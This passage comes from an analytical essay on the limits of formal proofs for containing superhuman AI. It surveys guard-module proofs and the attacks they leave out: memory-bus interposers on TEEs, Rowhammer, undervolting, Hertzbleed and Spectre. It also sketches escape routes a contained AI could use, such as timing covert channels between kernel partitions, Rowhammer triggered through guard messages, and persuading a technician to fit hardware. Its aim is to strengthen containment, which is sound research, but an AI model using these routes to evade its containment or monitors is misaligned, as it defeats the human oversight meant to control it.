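Wang and colleagues list nine ways to defeat the checking module and argue that each is blocked, but several of the arguments depend on one another. Nobody can tamper with the rules if the module, the signing software and the private keys are safe. The module is safe if the trusted computing platform beneath it is safe, since the platform checks the module's digital signature before loading it. The arguments that the platform can protect itself and that the keys cannot leak both assume there are no physical attacks. To deal with incomplete rules, they also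 assume that people can write rules adequate for foreseeable risks.

One published proof covers less than its threat model. It establishes that the platform loads the right module and concludes that every command the module passes on is acceptable, but it has no variable for the module's memory after loading. If a program could corrupt that memory, the attack would fall within the threat model because it came through software, but the proof would not rule it out.

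One of the proof's axioms is also false as written. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and the axiom is that two different inputs never share a fingerprint. Some inputs must share one, because there are more possible inputs than fingerprints. Wang and colleagues dismiss such matches as astronomically improbable. That is reasonable for accidental matches, but an adversary would search for one. The proof needs the weaker assumption that no feasible search would find one.

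The experiments do not test the threat model either. GPT-4o-mini was asked to plan routes across small grids, and the module rejected illegal moves. On 7-by-7 grids, the success rate rose from 10% to 100%, which is evidence that the module catches a weak model's mistakes.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the AI system as a superhuman adversary that knows all the safety rules and exactly how the checker works. The system must submit each action as a structured record. A fixed program translates the record into logic, and an SMT solver decides whether the action is consistent with the current state and the rules. In one test, the rules cap total transfers at 500. If an agent splits a large payment into small ones, the checker blocks the first payment that would take the total over 500.

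Wu and colleagues prove by induction that every state the system reaches obeys the rules. They assume that the agent cannot alter the rules or the solver, that every action passes through the checker, and that each action does in reality what its record describes. The second assumption is much like Moon and Varshney's assumption of effect exclusivity.

The last assumption matters more than it seems to. In the gate example, the solver searched for a way to break the rule and found none. Wu and colleagues' solver instead searches for a way to keep the rules, and the action goes ahead if the solver finds one. The two searches give the same answer when the record fixes every consequence of the action, as it does for a transfer of a known amount. If the record leaves a consequence open, the solver can fill in a harmless one, and the real consequence may be different.

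Wu and colleagues describe their approach as pessimistic about the AI system's reasoning and optimistic about the checker. They assume that the checker's hardware and memory remain intact, which excludes the software-caused memory corruption that Wang and colleagues include. They make no claim about physical compromise or side channels, which they leave to "orthogonal system-level countermeasures". They also acknowledge that if the people who write the rules forget one, the AI system can exploit the gap without breaking any rule.

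### The exclusions side by side

In the table below, "not modelled" means the formal proof has no variable for the item, even if its authors discuss it elsewhere.

| Proof | Physical access | Hardware faults | Timing | People | Manufacture | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Assumes no tampering | Assumes none | Not covered | Assumes correct set-up | Assumes the hardware matches the model | Checks compiler output on some architectures; trusts the prover |
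| Fadiheh and colleagues | Not modelled | Not modelled | Covered by clock cycle | Not modelled | Covers the design only | Trusts the property checker |
| Lau and colleagues | Excluded | Not modelled | Covered by clock cycle | Not modelled | Covers the design only | Trusts Rocq |
| Wang and colleagues | Excluded | In scope if software causes them, but not modelled | Not modelled | Assumes adequate rules | Not modelled | Not modelled |
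| Wu and colleagues | Excluded | Assumes none | Excluded | Assumes adequate rules | Not modelled | Trusts the solver and translator |

Timing is the only physical behaviour of a running machine that any of the five proofs covers, and the two that cover it measure it in whole clock cycles. None of the five covers physical access, and the two aimed at superhuman AI explicitly exclude it.

### Why authors leave these things out

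Proofs exclude some things because there is no adequate theory of them. A proof about people would need a mathematical description of when an administrator can be deceived, and nobody has a reliable one. For other exclusions, parts of the theory exist. The seL4 developers point out that research groups have separately verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, but that combining this work in one framework is still a serious scientific challenge.

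Proofs leave out other things because including them would take too much labour or computing time. According to Murray and colleagues, the correctness proof for seL4 took about six people four years. The integrity proof, which shows that programs cannot alter data without authorisation, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people only four months, because it could build on the correctness proof. The confidentiality proof took a team of the same size 21 months, even though it left out timing channels. For a processor, the constraint is partly computing time, which is why Fadiheh and colleagues use a short window.

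Authors also leave out threats that they expect another safeguard to handle. This is sensible engineering, since locking a door is easier than proving that hardware can withstand a drill. But the proof provides no evidence that the other safeguard exists or that it handles every threat left out.

Two sound proofs can each leave the same gap for the other to cover. Suppose engineers managed to run seL4 on the processor that Lau and colleagues verified, with an AI system in one partition and a confederate program in the next. The AI system sends a 1 by making a long system call just before its turn ends, and a 0 by making no call. The confederate reads each bit by checking whether its own turn starts late.

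The kernel proof's model leaves out time, so the proof does not rule out an AI system sending a message through its program's timing. The processor proof does not rule it out either, because the contract allows a program's timing to depend on which instructions it runs. Lau and colleagues leave it to the programmer to keep secrets from influencing which instructions run, but here the programmer is the AI system, so it can send the message without contradicting either theorem.

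## Physical access to the machine

Processor makers' security claims, like the five proofs in the table, exclude physical access. Since 2025, several research teams have shown what a person who opens the machine could do to its trusted execution environment (TEE).

### What a TEE promises

A TEE is meant for customers who run software on a computer that somebody else controls. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* describes two varieties. Intel's SGX protects selected code and data within one application, in an area called an enclave. Intel's TDX protects an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), as does SEV-SNP on AMD processors. In each case, the machine's other software, including the cloud provider's, should be unable to read or change what is inside.

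A TEE also offers *remote attestation*. The processor uses a key certified by the manufacturer to sign a report on which software is running under protection, and the customer can check the signature from anywhere.

Isolation and attestation could both support containment. Isolation would make it harder to steal an AI system's weights and run a copy outside its limits. Attestation would let an inspector in another country check that the system is running behind the approved containment software.

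The processor can hold only a small part of its data on the chip. The rest sits in separate memory modules and travels to and from them over the memory bus, a set of wires on the motherboard that anyone with the case open can reach. Intel and AMD therefore build an encryption engine into the processor's memory controller, as *YAVIN* (2026) explains, and it encrypts all data on its way to the modules. In simplified form, it computes

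*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *D*)

where *D* is a block of data, *a* is the address where the processor stores it, *K* is a secret key and *C* is the ciphertext that appears on the bus. Because the address is part of the calculation, the same data looks different at two different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. Encryption with this property is called *deterministic*.

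If a server keeps a yes-or-no decision, like the example chip's gate bit, in a block where nothing else ever changes, that block has only two possible ciphertexts. Someone who watches the bus cannot decrypt either one, but she can see when the decision changes. Once she learns from one known case which ciphertext means yes, she can read every later decision. Longer secrets are vulnerable too if a program handles them a few bits at a time, as much cryptographic code does. The addresses travel unencrypted, and Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker can infer a program's secrets from the pattern of addresses it uses.

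A known remedy is to add a counter *n* that goes up with every write, so that the ciphertext becomes *E*(*K*, *a*, *n*, *D*) and does not repeat. If the processor also stores the current value of *n*, it can tell when memory returns old data. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption on every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up such protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A terabyte contains about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so an eight-byte counter for each would fill 125 gigabytes. The counters would not fit on the processor, and if they were kept in ordinary memory, they would need protection of their own.

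### Three attacks in 2025

All three attacks used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attackers also controlled the server's software.

The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built an interposer that reads memory traffic without altering it. The device can be built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers used it on an Intel server with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now in common use on servers, and compiled a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to data with few possible values. They used this dictionary to recover the key that SGX uses for attestation.

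Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that costs less than 50 euros and changes signals on the bus instead of reading them. The interposer makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address she is allowed to use. Intel describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The attack also works against AMD's servers. KU Leuven says that it leaves no trace, and that data-centre maintenance staff and governments engaged in large-scale surveillance are among those who could carry it out.

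TEE.fail (Chuang and colleagues) extended the listening attack to DDR5, the newer type of memory that current server processors use. Lee and colleagues had put the cost of a similar set-up for older memory at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. They extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertexts from the provider's software, but it does not hide them from someone monitoring the wires.

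### One key, any number of machines

An attestation report supports the following inference:

the signature is valid, and the key has never left a genuine TEE ⇒ the report is true.

The customer can check the first condition herself, but she has to take the second on trust. Chuang and colleagues violated the second by extracting the key, which let them sign any report about software running on any computer, with no TEE involved. SGX and TDX both base their attestation on a single program signed by Intel, so a key from that program was enough to forge reports for either.

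The attacker does not need access to the customer's machine. She can buy a server of the right model, extract its key, and use it to sign attestations for other computers. Guarding the data centre does not prevent this, because a customer who checks only the signature cannot tell whether the customer's software is running there or on the attacker's computer.

Chuang and colleagues tried this on a chat interface to a language model, built with dstack, a development kit for running software inside TDX. They used a forged report and an attestation borrowed from an Nvidia processor in a different computer to run the program without TEE protection while it still passed Nvidia's checks. An operator could use the same method to show a foreign inspector a valid report for a containment system that was not running. The containment proof would still be correct, but it would apply to a program that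 the machine was not running.

When machines share a secret, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them to get it. Secret, a blockchain network meant to keep transactions private, stores the same master key in an SGX enclave on every participating computer. Chuang and colleagues obtained a private key from one computer's enclave and used it to get the master key for the whole network.

### The manufacturers' replies

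Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel said that attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM are "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" of its memory encryption. It noted that it had published this limit in 2021, and it did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel added in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the DDR5 attack did not change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, "since physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

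The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees. Physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", he wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Many customers do use TEEs for protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. But the manufacturers' view is consistent with their technical documents, which leave physical security to the provider. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a gap between the threat model and actual use. That seems the fairest account, because Intel and AMD stated the assumption openly and some customers then relied on TEEs where it was false.

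In September 2026, Intel and AMD placed a fourth attack outside their threat models. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an interposer that drops writes to DDR5 memory. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor treats it as current. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slowed memory bus, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports on TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and reports that the effect on SEV-SNP was more limited.

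Their practice has changed a little more than their stated position. After researchers reported a way to run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's chips, AMD called the attack out of scope because it required physical access, but released fixes anyway (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). On its newer server processors, Intel recommends an integrity mode that adds a check value to stored data. This gives extra protection against address manipulation like that in Battering RAM, but in general a check value cannot reveal a lost write if the old data and the old check value both remain. Intel has also announced that it will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors, but it does not give security as the reason, and TDX will continue.

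A software update cannot fix the underlying weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot alter the encryption engine in existing processors, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware. Sakurai instead proposes that customers check who owns the machine they are using. The owner signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the customer checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches the one in the certificate. A key stolen from a server in a garage then fails the check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's processor. Intel has developed a similar scheme, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

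These schemes address an attacker who owns a different machine, but not one who has physical access to the listed machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes the latter on the grounds that the organisation is responsible for its own physical security.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Banks and certificate authorities faced the problem of hostile hands long before cloud computing, and they keep their most valuable keys in tamper-responding modules. The main standard for these is FIPS 140-3, which the US government adopted in 2019. Its physical requirements rise through four levels:

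1. The module uses ordinary production-quality components.
2. Seals or coatings show afterwards that someone has tampered with the module.
3. The enclosure is strong, and if it has a cover or door, opening it makes the module erase its secret keys.
4. A protective envelope detects penetration from any direction and triggers erasure at once. The module must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and against deliberately induced faults.

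The temperature requirement exists because memory chips can keep their contents for some time without power if they are cold enough. An attacker might otherwise freeze a module, cut its power before it could erase its keys, and then read them.

Erasure works well for keys because they are small. A module can wipe a 32-byte key almost instantly, making terabytes of data encrypted under it unreadable. Erasure is less suited to containment. If an intruder bypasses the example chip by running a new cable from the server straight to the network, wiping the chip's keys does not close that route. Erasure would help only if the AI system could not run without the keys, or if the enclosure surrounded the AI system as well. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a module that encloses the AI system, but one would be much harder to build than a bank's key store. A large AI accelerator can give off a kilowatt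 of heat, and every pipe or metal plate that carries heat out of the enclosure has to pass through the layer meant to detect holes.

To certify a module, an accredited laboratory examines the design and tests samples of a particular version. At the higher levels, its staff also try to break in. If they fail, that is good evidence that the module resists the tools and techniques they used, and a careful laboratory uses many. But the proof for the example chip covered every possible message, and no comparable proof covers every angle, drill bit, solvent and temperature an attacker might use. Researchers have proposed ways to prove that tamper detection works, but FIPS 140-3 does not require such a proof.

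New methods of attack also appear after certification. Many chips are protected by a wire mesh on the front, above the transistors. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker can thin the chip from behind, then watch the transistors switch or disturb them with a laser, without touching the mesh. AMD plans a family of chips with a second layer of silicon bonded to the back, which detects attacks and prevents the chip from starting if the layer is removed. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. It still treats this kind of attack as outside the threat model for its older programmable chips.

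### A sealed module that gave up its keys

Banks used the IBM 4758, a security module on a plug-in card, to protect the cryptographic keys for cash-machine transactions. Its circuits sat inside a membrane that detected penetration, and it had sensors for temperature, voltage and radiation. In 1998, it was certified at Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the standard then in force.

In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed how to extract the keys from a cryptographic module running IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture, without opening the module. They used commands that the software accepted from its operators. The software exported secret keys only in encrypted form, under another key that the module held, and was supposed to require at least two people for anything dangerous. Bond and Clayton found that one person with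 a single permission could use a series of legitimate commands to introduce a key that looked strong but was weak enough to guess. The software would then export its strong keys under the weak one. They needed about 20 minutes with the module, a $995 circuit board, and two days of computing to find the weak key. IBM later changed the software.

The certificate was accurate, but it covered only the hardware and the software that started it up, and the flaw was in the banking application that ran on top. A proof like the one by Athalye and colleagues might have missed the flaw too, since it rules out only leaks that the specification does not allow. If a specification allowed the commands that Bond and Clayton used, a module could meet it and still leak its keys.

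The case is a warning about where to spend effort. The 4758's enclosure was built to resist drilling, but an AI system connected to the device would have been unable to drill into it and could still have sent it commands.

### An adversary without hands

All the interposer attacks need somebody to fit a circuit board, which an AI system on a server cannot do for itself. For it to gain physical reach, at least one of the following would have to be true:

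- The AI system can command a robot that is able to get to the machine, open it and work on small parts, and nobody intervenes.
- The AI system can control equipment that is already attached to the machine. Many servers contain a separate management processor through which staff can switch the power or adjust the fans from a distance.
- A person does the work, whether because the AI system has induced them to or for reasons of their own.

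The robot and any person working for the AI system need instructions from it. From behind the example chip, the AI system can send them only by choosing among approved messages or by using an excluded channel that it has already found. Physical access would therefore usually enlarge an existing leak rather than create the first one. The exception is a person with her own motives, such as a thief who wants the weights, because she needs no message from the AI system.

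Someone who can open the server for a few minutes might not bother with an interposer, because they could connect a cable that bypasses the guard or leave with a storage drive. Interposers matter most when the data on the drive is encrypted, or when a distant party relies on attestation and the operator wants to deceive that party.

There is a good case for leaving physical access out of the proof when the site is guarded. Sakurai notes that an interposer attack is impossible if the attacker cannot reach the machine. Locks, cameras and guards are well suited to keeping attackers away, and the people who run the site can check those defences by ordinary inspection. They can also ban robots from the room and disconnect the management processor from any network the AI system can reach. Greater intelligence does not help the AI system through a locked door unless something on the other side acts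 for it. The interposer attacks require control of the software as well as access to the hardware, so the operators can also ensure that nobody who can open the case is able to log in.

The case is weaker if the proof assumes that nobody touches the machine. Memory modules fail and technicians replace them, so over several years of service that assumption will almost certainly be false. Operators need the more modest assumption that only authorised people open the machine and that they fit only genuine parts. An interposer that takes minutes to install and runs at full speed makes it harder to check that the parts are genuine. Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle to such an attack, because the DDRop team has published its design and code, and a superhuman AI could explain to an ordinary technician whatever the documents left unclear.

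A locked room also does not protect against software that can produce the same effect as an interposer. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that requires no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that a cloud provider can alter the firmware that configures a server at startup so that certain memory writes never arrive. The processor then reports that its protections are in place when they are not, and the provider can read protected memory and forge attestation reports. DDRop also works by losing writes, but it needs a circuit board in the memory slot, whereas an AI system would need only control of the firmware to use Fabricked. AMD's threat model already treats that firmware as untrusted, so the company accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability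 and issued updates.

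## Physical effects missing from the formal model

Locking the server room supports the assumption that nobody touches the machine, but not the separate assumption that the hardware behaves as its formal model predicts. People often conflate the two, partly because lists of assumptions combine them. For example, the hardware entry in the seL4 developers' list covers tampering, agreement with the formal model and operating conditions. An interposer violates the assumption about tampering. Software can violate the other two assumptions without anyone touching the machine, and an AI system on a server can run software.

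### Memory that changes when nobody writes to it

Most computers use DRAM as their main memory. It stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors sit in a grid. To read one, the chip raises the voltage on a wire along its row, which copies the whole row into a buffer. Charge leaks over time, so the computer has to refresh every row regularly, which for the older DDR3 memory means every 64 milliseconds.

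Proofs about computers usually describe memory more simply, as a function *M* that gives the value stored at each address. Reading leaves *M* unchanged. Writing the value *v* to address *a* produces a new function *M′*, where

*M′*(*a*) = *v*, and *M′*(*b*) = *M*(*b*) for every other address *b*.

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that reading or writing one address in real memory can change data at others. If a program makes the chip open and close the same row often enough, the changing voltage on that row's wire makes cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. Some lose so much charge before the next refresh that their bits flip, even though the program never accessed those addresses. This effect is now called Rowhammer.

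The researchers tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and caused errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The most sensitive cells failed after 139,000 openings of a nearby row. A row can open about once every 50 nanoseconds, or 1.28 million times between refreshes, which is about nine times as many as an attacker needs. In the worst case, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

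Kim and colleagues also ran a short program on ordinary Intel and AMD computers. The program only read memory and needed no special privileges. It changed nearly 23,000 bits in a two-gigabyte module on one Intel processor, and 59 on an AMD processor that accessed memory about half as fast. A second program that read from only one address changed none, because the memory row stayed open instead of repeatedly opening and closing.

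Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows, violates the assumption that hardware works as the formal model predicts. In 2014, Kim and colleagues found the effect in most of the memory modules they tested, five years after the seL4 developers finished their correctness proof. Every step of the proof remained valid, but its description of memory was false for those modules.

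The proof for the example chip has the same weakness if the approved list is in DRAM. The proof treats the list as fixed because no message causes a write to it, but messages do cause reads. If each message made the chip open one particular row once, the AI system would have to send about 2.2 million messages a second to reach 139,000 openings in 64 milliseconds. That is 70 megabytes a second, which a gigabit cable can carry. Designers who knew about the problem could avoid it by keeping the list in static memory, which does not store bits as charge that needs refreshing.

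According to Kim and colleagues, manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that memory cells can disturb one another, and they tested their products for it. Intel filed patent applications about "row hammer" in 2012, two years before the paper, but the formal models still did not include the effect.

### Defences against Rowhammer

Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, a defence in which the memory chip tracks rows that are opened unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers learned to overwhelm the tracker by opening decoy rows as well. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such attack on DDR4, the successor to DDR3, changed up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte.

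DDR5, the newest common type of memory, has more sophisticated trackers. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how these trackers behave and changed bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. On a computer with default settings, they used the changed bits to gain full administrative control in as little as 109 seconds. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the computer as an off-the-shelf workstation with an AMD processor and SK Hynix memory, and leaves open how far the findings apply to other equipment.

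Graphics processors (GPUs), which run many AI systems, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. The attack changed only eight bits, but such changes to a machine-learning model's weights could reduce its accuracy by up to 80%. The same researchers found no changed bits on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. *GPUBreach* (2026) attacked the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. A kernel that isolates programs relies on similar tables, so one wrong bit in the right place can undo the separation that a proof establishes.

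NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence. Such memory stores extra bits with each block of data. On these GPUs, the block is probably 16 bytes, and the hardware can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the hardware "corrects" a bit that was right. The guarantee is therefore

at most one wrong bit per block ⇒ the program reads the right data.

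If memory errors are rare and independent, it is reasonable to assume that three bits won't fail together. When each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, three particular bits will fail together once in 10¹⁸ cases. But an attacker who concentrates on one part of memory produces errors that are neither rare nor independent.

Lin and colleagues tested this defence. They found a way to disturb the target row much more heavily relative to the decoys. With error correction off, they changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, compared with 16 per gigabyte for *GPUHammer*. The changes included 387 double errors and two triple errors within single blocks.

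With error correction turned on for the A6000, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one shut the GPU down until someone reset it. The attack also gave the attacker control of the machine. The GPU takes about ten milliseconds to stop after it detects a double error, and a program can use the wrong data in the meantime. A model in which the hardware stops as soon as it detects an error would leave out this delay.

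These GPUs use GDDR6 memory, while accelerators in AI data centres typically use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the results do not carry over directly. However, memory cells can also disturb one another in other ways. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes an effect that travels along the columns of the grid instead of reaching only nearby rows. The paper tested 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM chips, and found that some made errors within the normal refresh interval under normal operating conditions. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) also discusses RowPress, in which a row disturbs others because it stays open too long. In newer chips from one manufacturer, every row is vulnerable to RowPress, compared with about 60% of rows in older chips. Disturbance gets worse as manufacturers make the cells smaller.

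Engineers could bring Rowhammer into the proof. Kim and colleagues proposed that whenever a row opens, the memory should refresh the nearby rows with a small probability *p*. In simplified form, the chance that a nearby row goes without a refresh for *N* openings is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is 0.001 and *N* is 139,000, this is about 10⁻⁶⁰. The figure holds for any pattern of accesses, as long as the program choosing the pattern cannot predict the random refreshes. Marazzi and colleagues prefer a counter for every row, which would let the memory refresh a row's neighbours before the row had been opened a set number of times.

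Either defence would replace the assumption that reading never changes memory with the weaker assumption that fewer than *N* openings are harmless and only nearby rows are at risk. The protection depends heavily on the value of *N*, which comes from tests on samples. If a newer chip failed after 5,000 openings, the same *p* would leave a neighbour unprotected about 0.7% of the time. *ColumnDisturb* gives a reason to doubt that only nearby rows are at risk.

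### Voltage and clock speed under software control

The seL4 developers also assume that the hardware stays within its operating conditions. A processor's clock gives each step of a calculation a fixed amount of time. The transistors need to finish switching within that time, and they switch more slowly when the voltage is lower. If *d*(*V*, *T*) is the delay along the slowest path through the circuit at voltage *V* and temperature *T*, and *f* is the clock frequency, a processor is reliable only if

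*d*(*V*, *T*) < 1/*f*.

A processor may store a result before it is ready, leaving some bits wrong. Formal models of processors mostly omit this failure by assuming that every step finishes on time.

Many processors let software adjust the voltage and frequency to save power. In December 2019, researchers from the University of Birmingham, KU Leuven and Graz University of Technology disclosed Plundervolt, an attack that used this feature on Intel processors. They lowered the voltage slightly to make the processor miscalculate inside an SGX enclave, then used the errors to recover cryptographic keys. Encrypting or checking the enclave's memory did not prevent this, because the errors occurred before the results were stored.

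Multiplication was among the operations that failed at low voltage, so even a multiplier with a proof like those by Hofstadler and colleagues could return a wrong product. A guard that checks signatures would then rely on arithmetic that no longer matched the proof.

A Plundervolt attacker needs administrator privileges to change the voltage. SGX was supposed to withstand a hostile administrator, so Intel accepted the attack as a vulnerability and released updates that let the machine's owner lock the setting. An AI system without those privileges could not use the same method. Engineers can therefore divide the assumption about operating conditions into two claims. The physical claim is that the chip computes correctly throughout a certain range of voltages, and the software claim is that nothing the AI system controls can take the voltage outside that range. Engineers can support the physical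 claim with measurements and try to prove the software claim.

### Power use that shows up as time

Several of the proofs described earlier exclude power consumption. The usual justification is that an attacker would need a probe on the machine, which a locked room prevents. Hertzbleed, an attack disclosed in 2022, showed that an attacker may not need a probe.

A modern processor changes its clock speed to stay within limits on power and heat. The amount of power it uses depends partly on its data, because changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes energy. Data can therefore affect the clock speed, and the clock speed affects how long a program takes:

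elapsed time = number of cycles ÷ cycles per second.

A program that always takes three billion cycles finishes in 1.000 seconds at 3.00 gigahertz and in about 1.003 seconds at 2.99 gigahertz. Programmers had written cryptographic software to take the same number of cycles whatever the secret key was. Hertzbleed recovered keys from such software over a network by measuring a server's response times. Its target was SIKE, an encryption scheme that mathematicians broke by other means later the same year, but the effect is not specific to SIKE.

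Hertzbleed, which exploits the way a processor's clock speed can depend on its power use, contradicts the assumption that the formal model includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 developers already know that their model doesn't. The attack is a bigger problem for proofs that do include timing, such as the one by Lau and colleagues, which counts only whole clock cycles. If engineers used that processor design in a machine whose clock speed varied with power use, the theorem would still hold, but an observer with an ordinary clock might learn something about the secret.

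Sending information is easier for an AI system than stealing a key is for an attacker, because the AI system can choose its own data. It could perform heavy calculations for a 1 and light ones for a 0, and a program elsewhere on the same processor could read the bits by measuring changes in its own speed. Running the processor at a fixed frequency closes this channel but reduces performance. The loss would matter little for a small guard chip and much more for the accelerators that run the AI system.

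### Instructions that the processor takes back

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits instructions that a processor runs ahead of time on a guess and then discards. It involves no wrong bits or unusual voltages. The processor's manual describes only the results the processor keeps, and those are still correct during an attack.

Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before it reads the entry. An attacker who has led the processor to predict that the check will succeed can request a position beyond the end of the list. The processor briefly reads whatever is there, perhaps part of a password, and uses it to compute the next address to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the values, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker can then time later reads to find out which address was loaded, and so work out the secret.

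Spectre also violates the assumption that the model includes every information channel. It does not invalidate a proof that one program cannot alter another's memory, because discarded instructions never change stored values. But it may undermine a containment proof that relies on a secret. If the guard releases any message with a valid signature, and the AI system shares a processor with the program that signs messages, a leaked signing key would let the AI system approve its own messages even though the guard still meets its specification.

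Spectre exploits speculative execution and the cache, which are both part of the processor's digital design, so leakage contracts and verification tools can take them into account. Digital designs do not describe Rowhammer or the relation between a circuit's voltage and its speed. Engineers need a different kind of model for these effects, and they have to know which physical effects to include in it.

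### A circuit that used effects nobody had modelled

An experiment from the 1990s shows how a search can find physical effects missing from the formal model without any knowledge of physics. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections can be rearranged by software. He presented the work at a conference in 1996 and published it in 1997 as *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

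The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its input was a square wave that alternated between high and low voltage either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second, and its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. He also restricted the circuit to a 10-by-10 corner of a 64-by-64 array of cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

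A string of 1,800 bits configured the 100 cells. The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and measured the average output voltage. The score depended on the difference between the averages for the two tones. The program then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering the better performers. It repeated this for 5,000 generations. The roughly 250,000 trials, at five seconds each, took two to three weeks.

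None of the original 50 circuits showed any ability to tell the tones apart. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the best circuit could tell the tones apart, with some rapid glitches, and by about generation 4,100 the last visible errors had gone.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path through the wires and cells to the output and removed everything without such a path, which eliminated about half. He assumed that every input to a cell could affect that cell's output, even where the cell's logical function ruled it out. Under the chip's digital model, this analysis essentially proves that the removed cells cannot affect the output.

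Thompson fixed cells at constant values, one after another, to see whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no path to the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit perform much worse. He suggested that these cells might be affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the experiment, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. He thought the circuit would probably fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips are exactly alike. He did not report a test on a second chip, but he did move the circuit to a different region of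 the same one. Its score fell by about 7%, although another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

The program that found this circuit contained no model of a transistor. It could use an effect missing from the digital model because it tested every candidate on the real chip. It could also rearrange the hardware directly, and it received a precise score after every trial. The designers of a containment device can try to deny an AI system both of these advantages. The score had to be informative, since Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. How much this tells us about an adversary that can reason about physics is a separate question.

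### A proof from the laws of physics

Tegmark claims that provable safety can rest on the laws of physics, which no intelligence can break. Quantum key distribution (QKD) is a good test of how much security such a proof can provide, because cryptographers have based its security on quantum mechanics since the 1980s, companies sell it, and other researchers have tried to defeat it.

QKD lets two people, Alice and Bob, create a secret key even though an eavesdropper, Eve, can interfere with everything that passes between them. In BB84, the original protocol, Alice sends single photons. She encodes each bit in one of two ways, called bases, which she picks at random. Bob measures each photon in a basis he also picks at random. If he picks the same basis as Alice, he gets her bit, and otherwise his result is random. Afterwards they announce their bases publicly and keep only the bits for which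 the bases matched.

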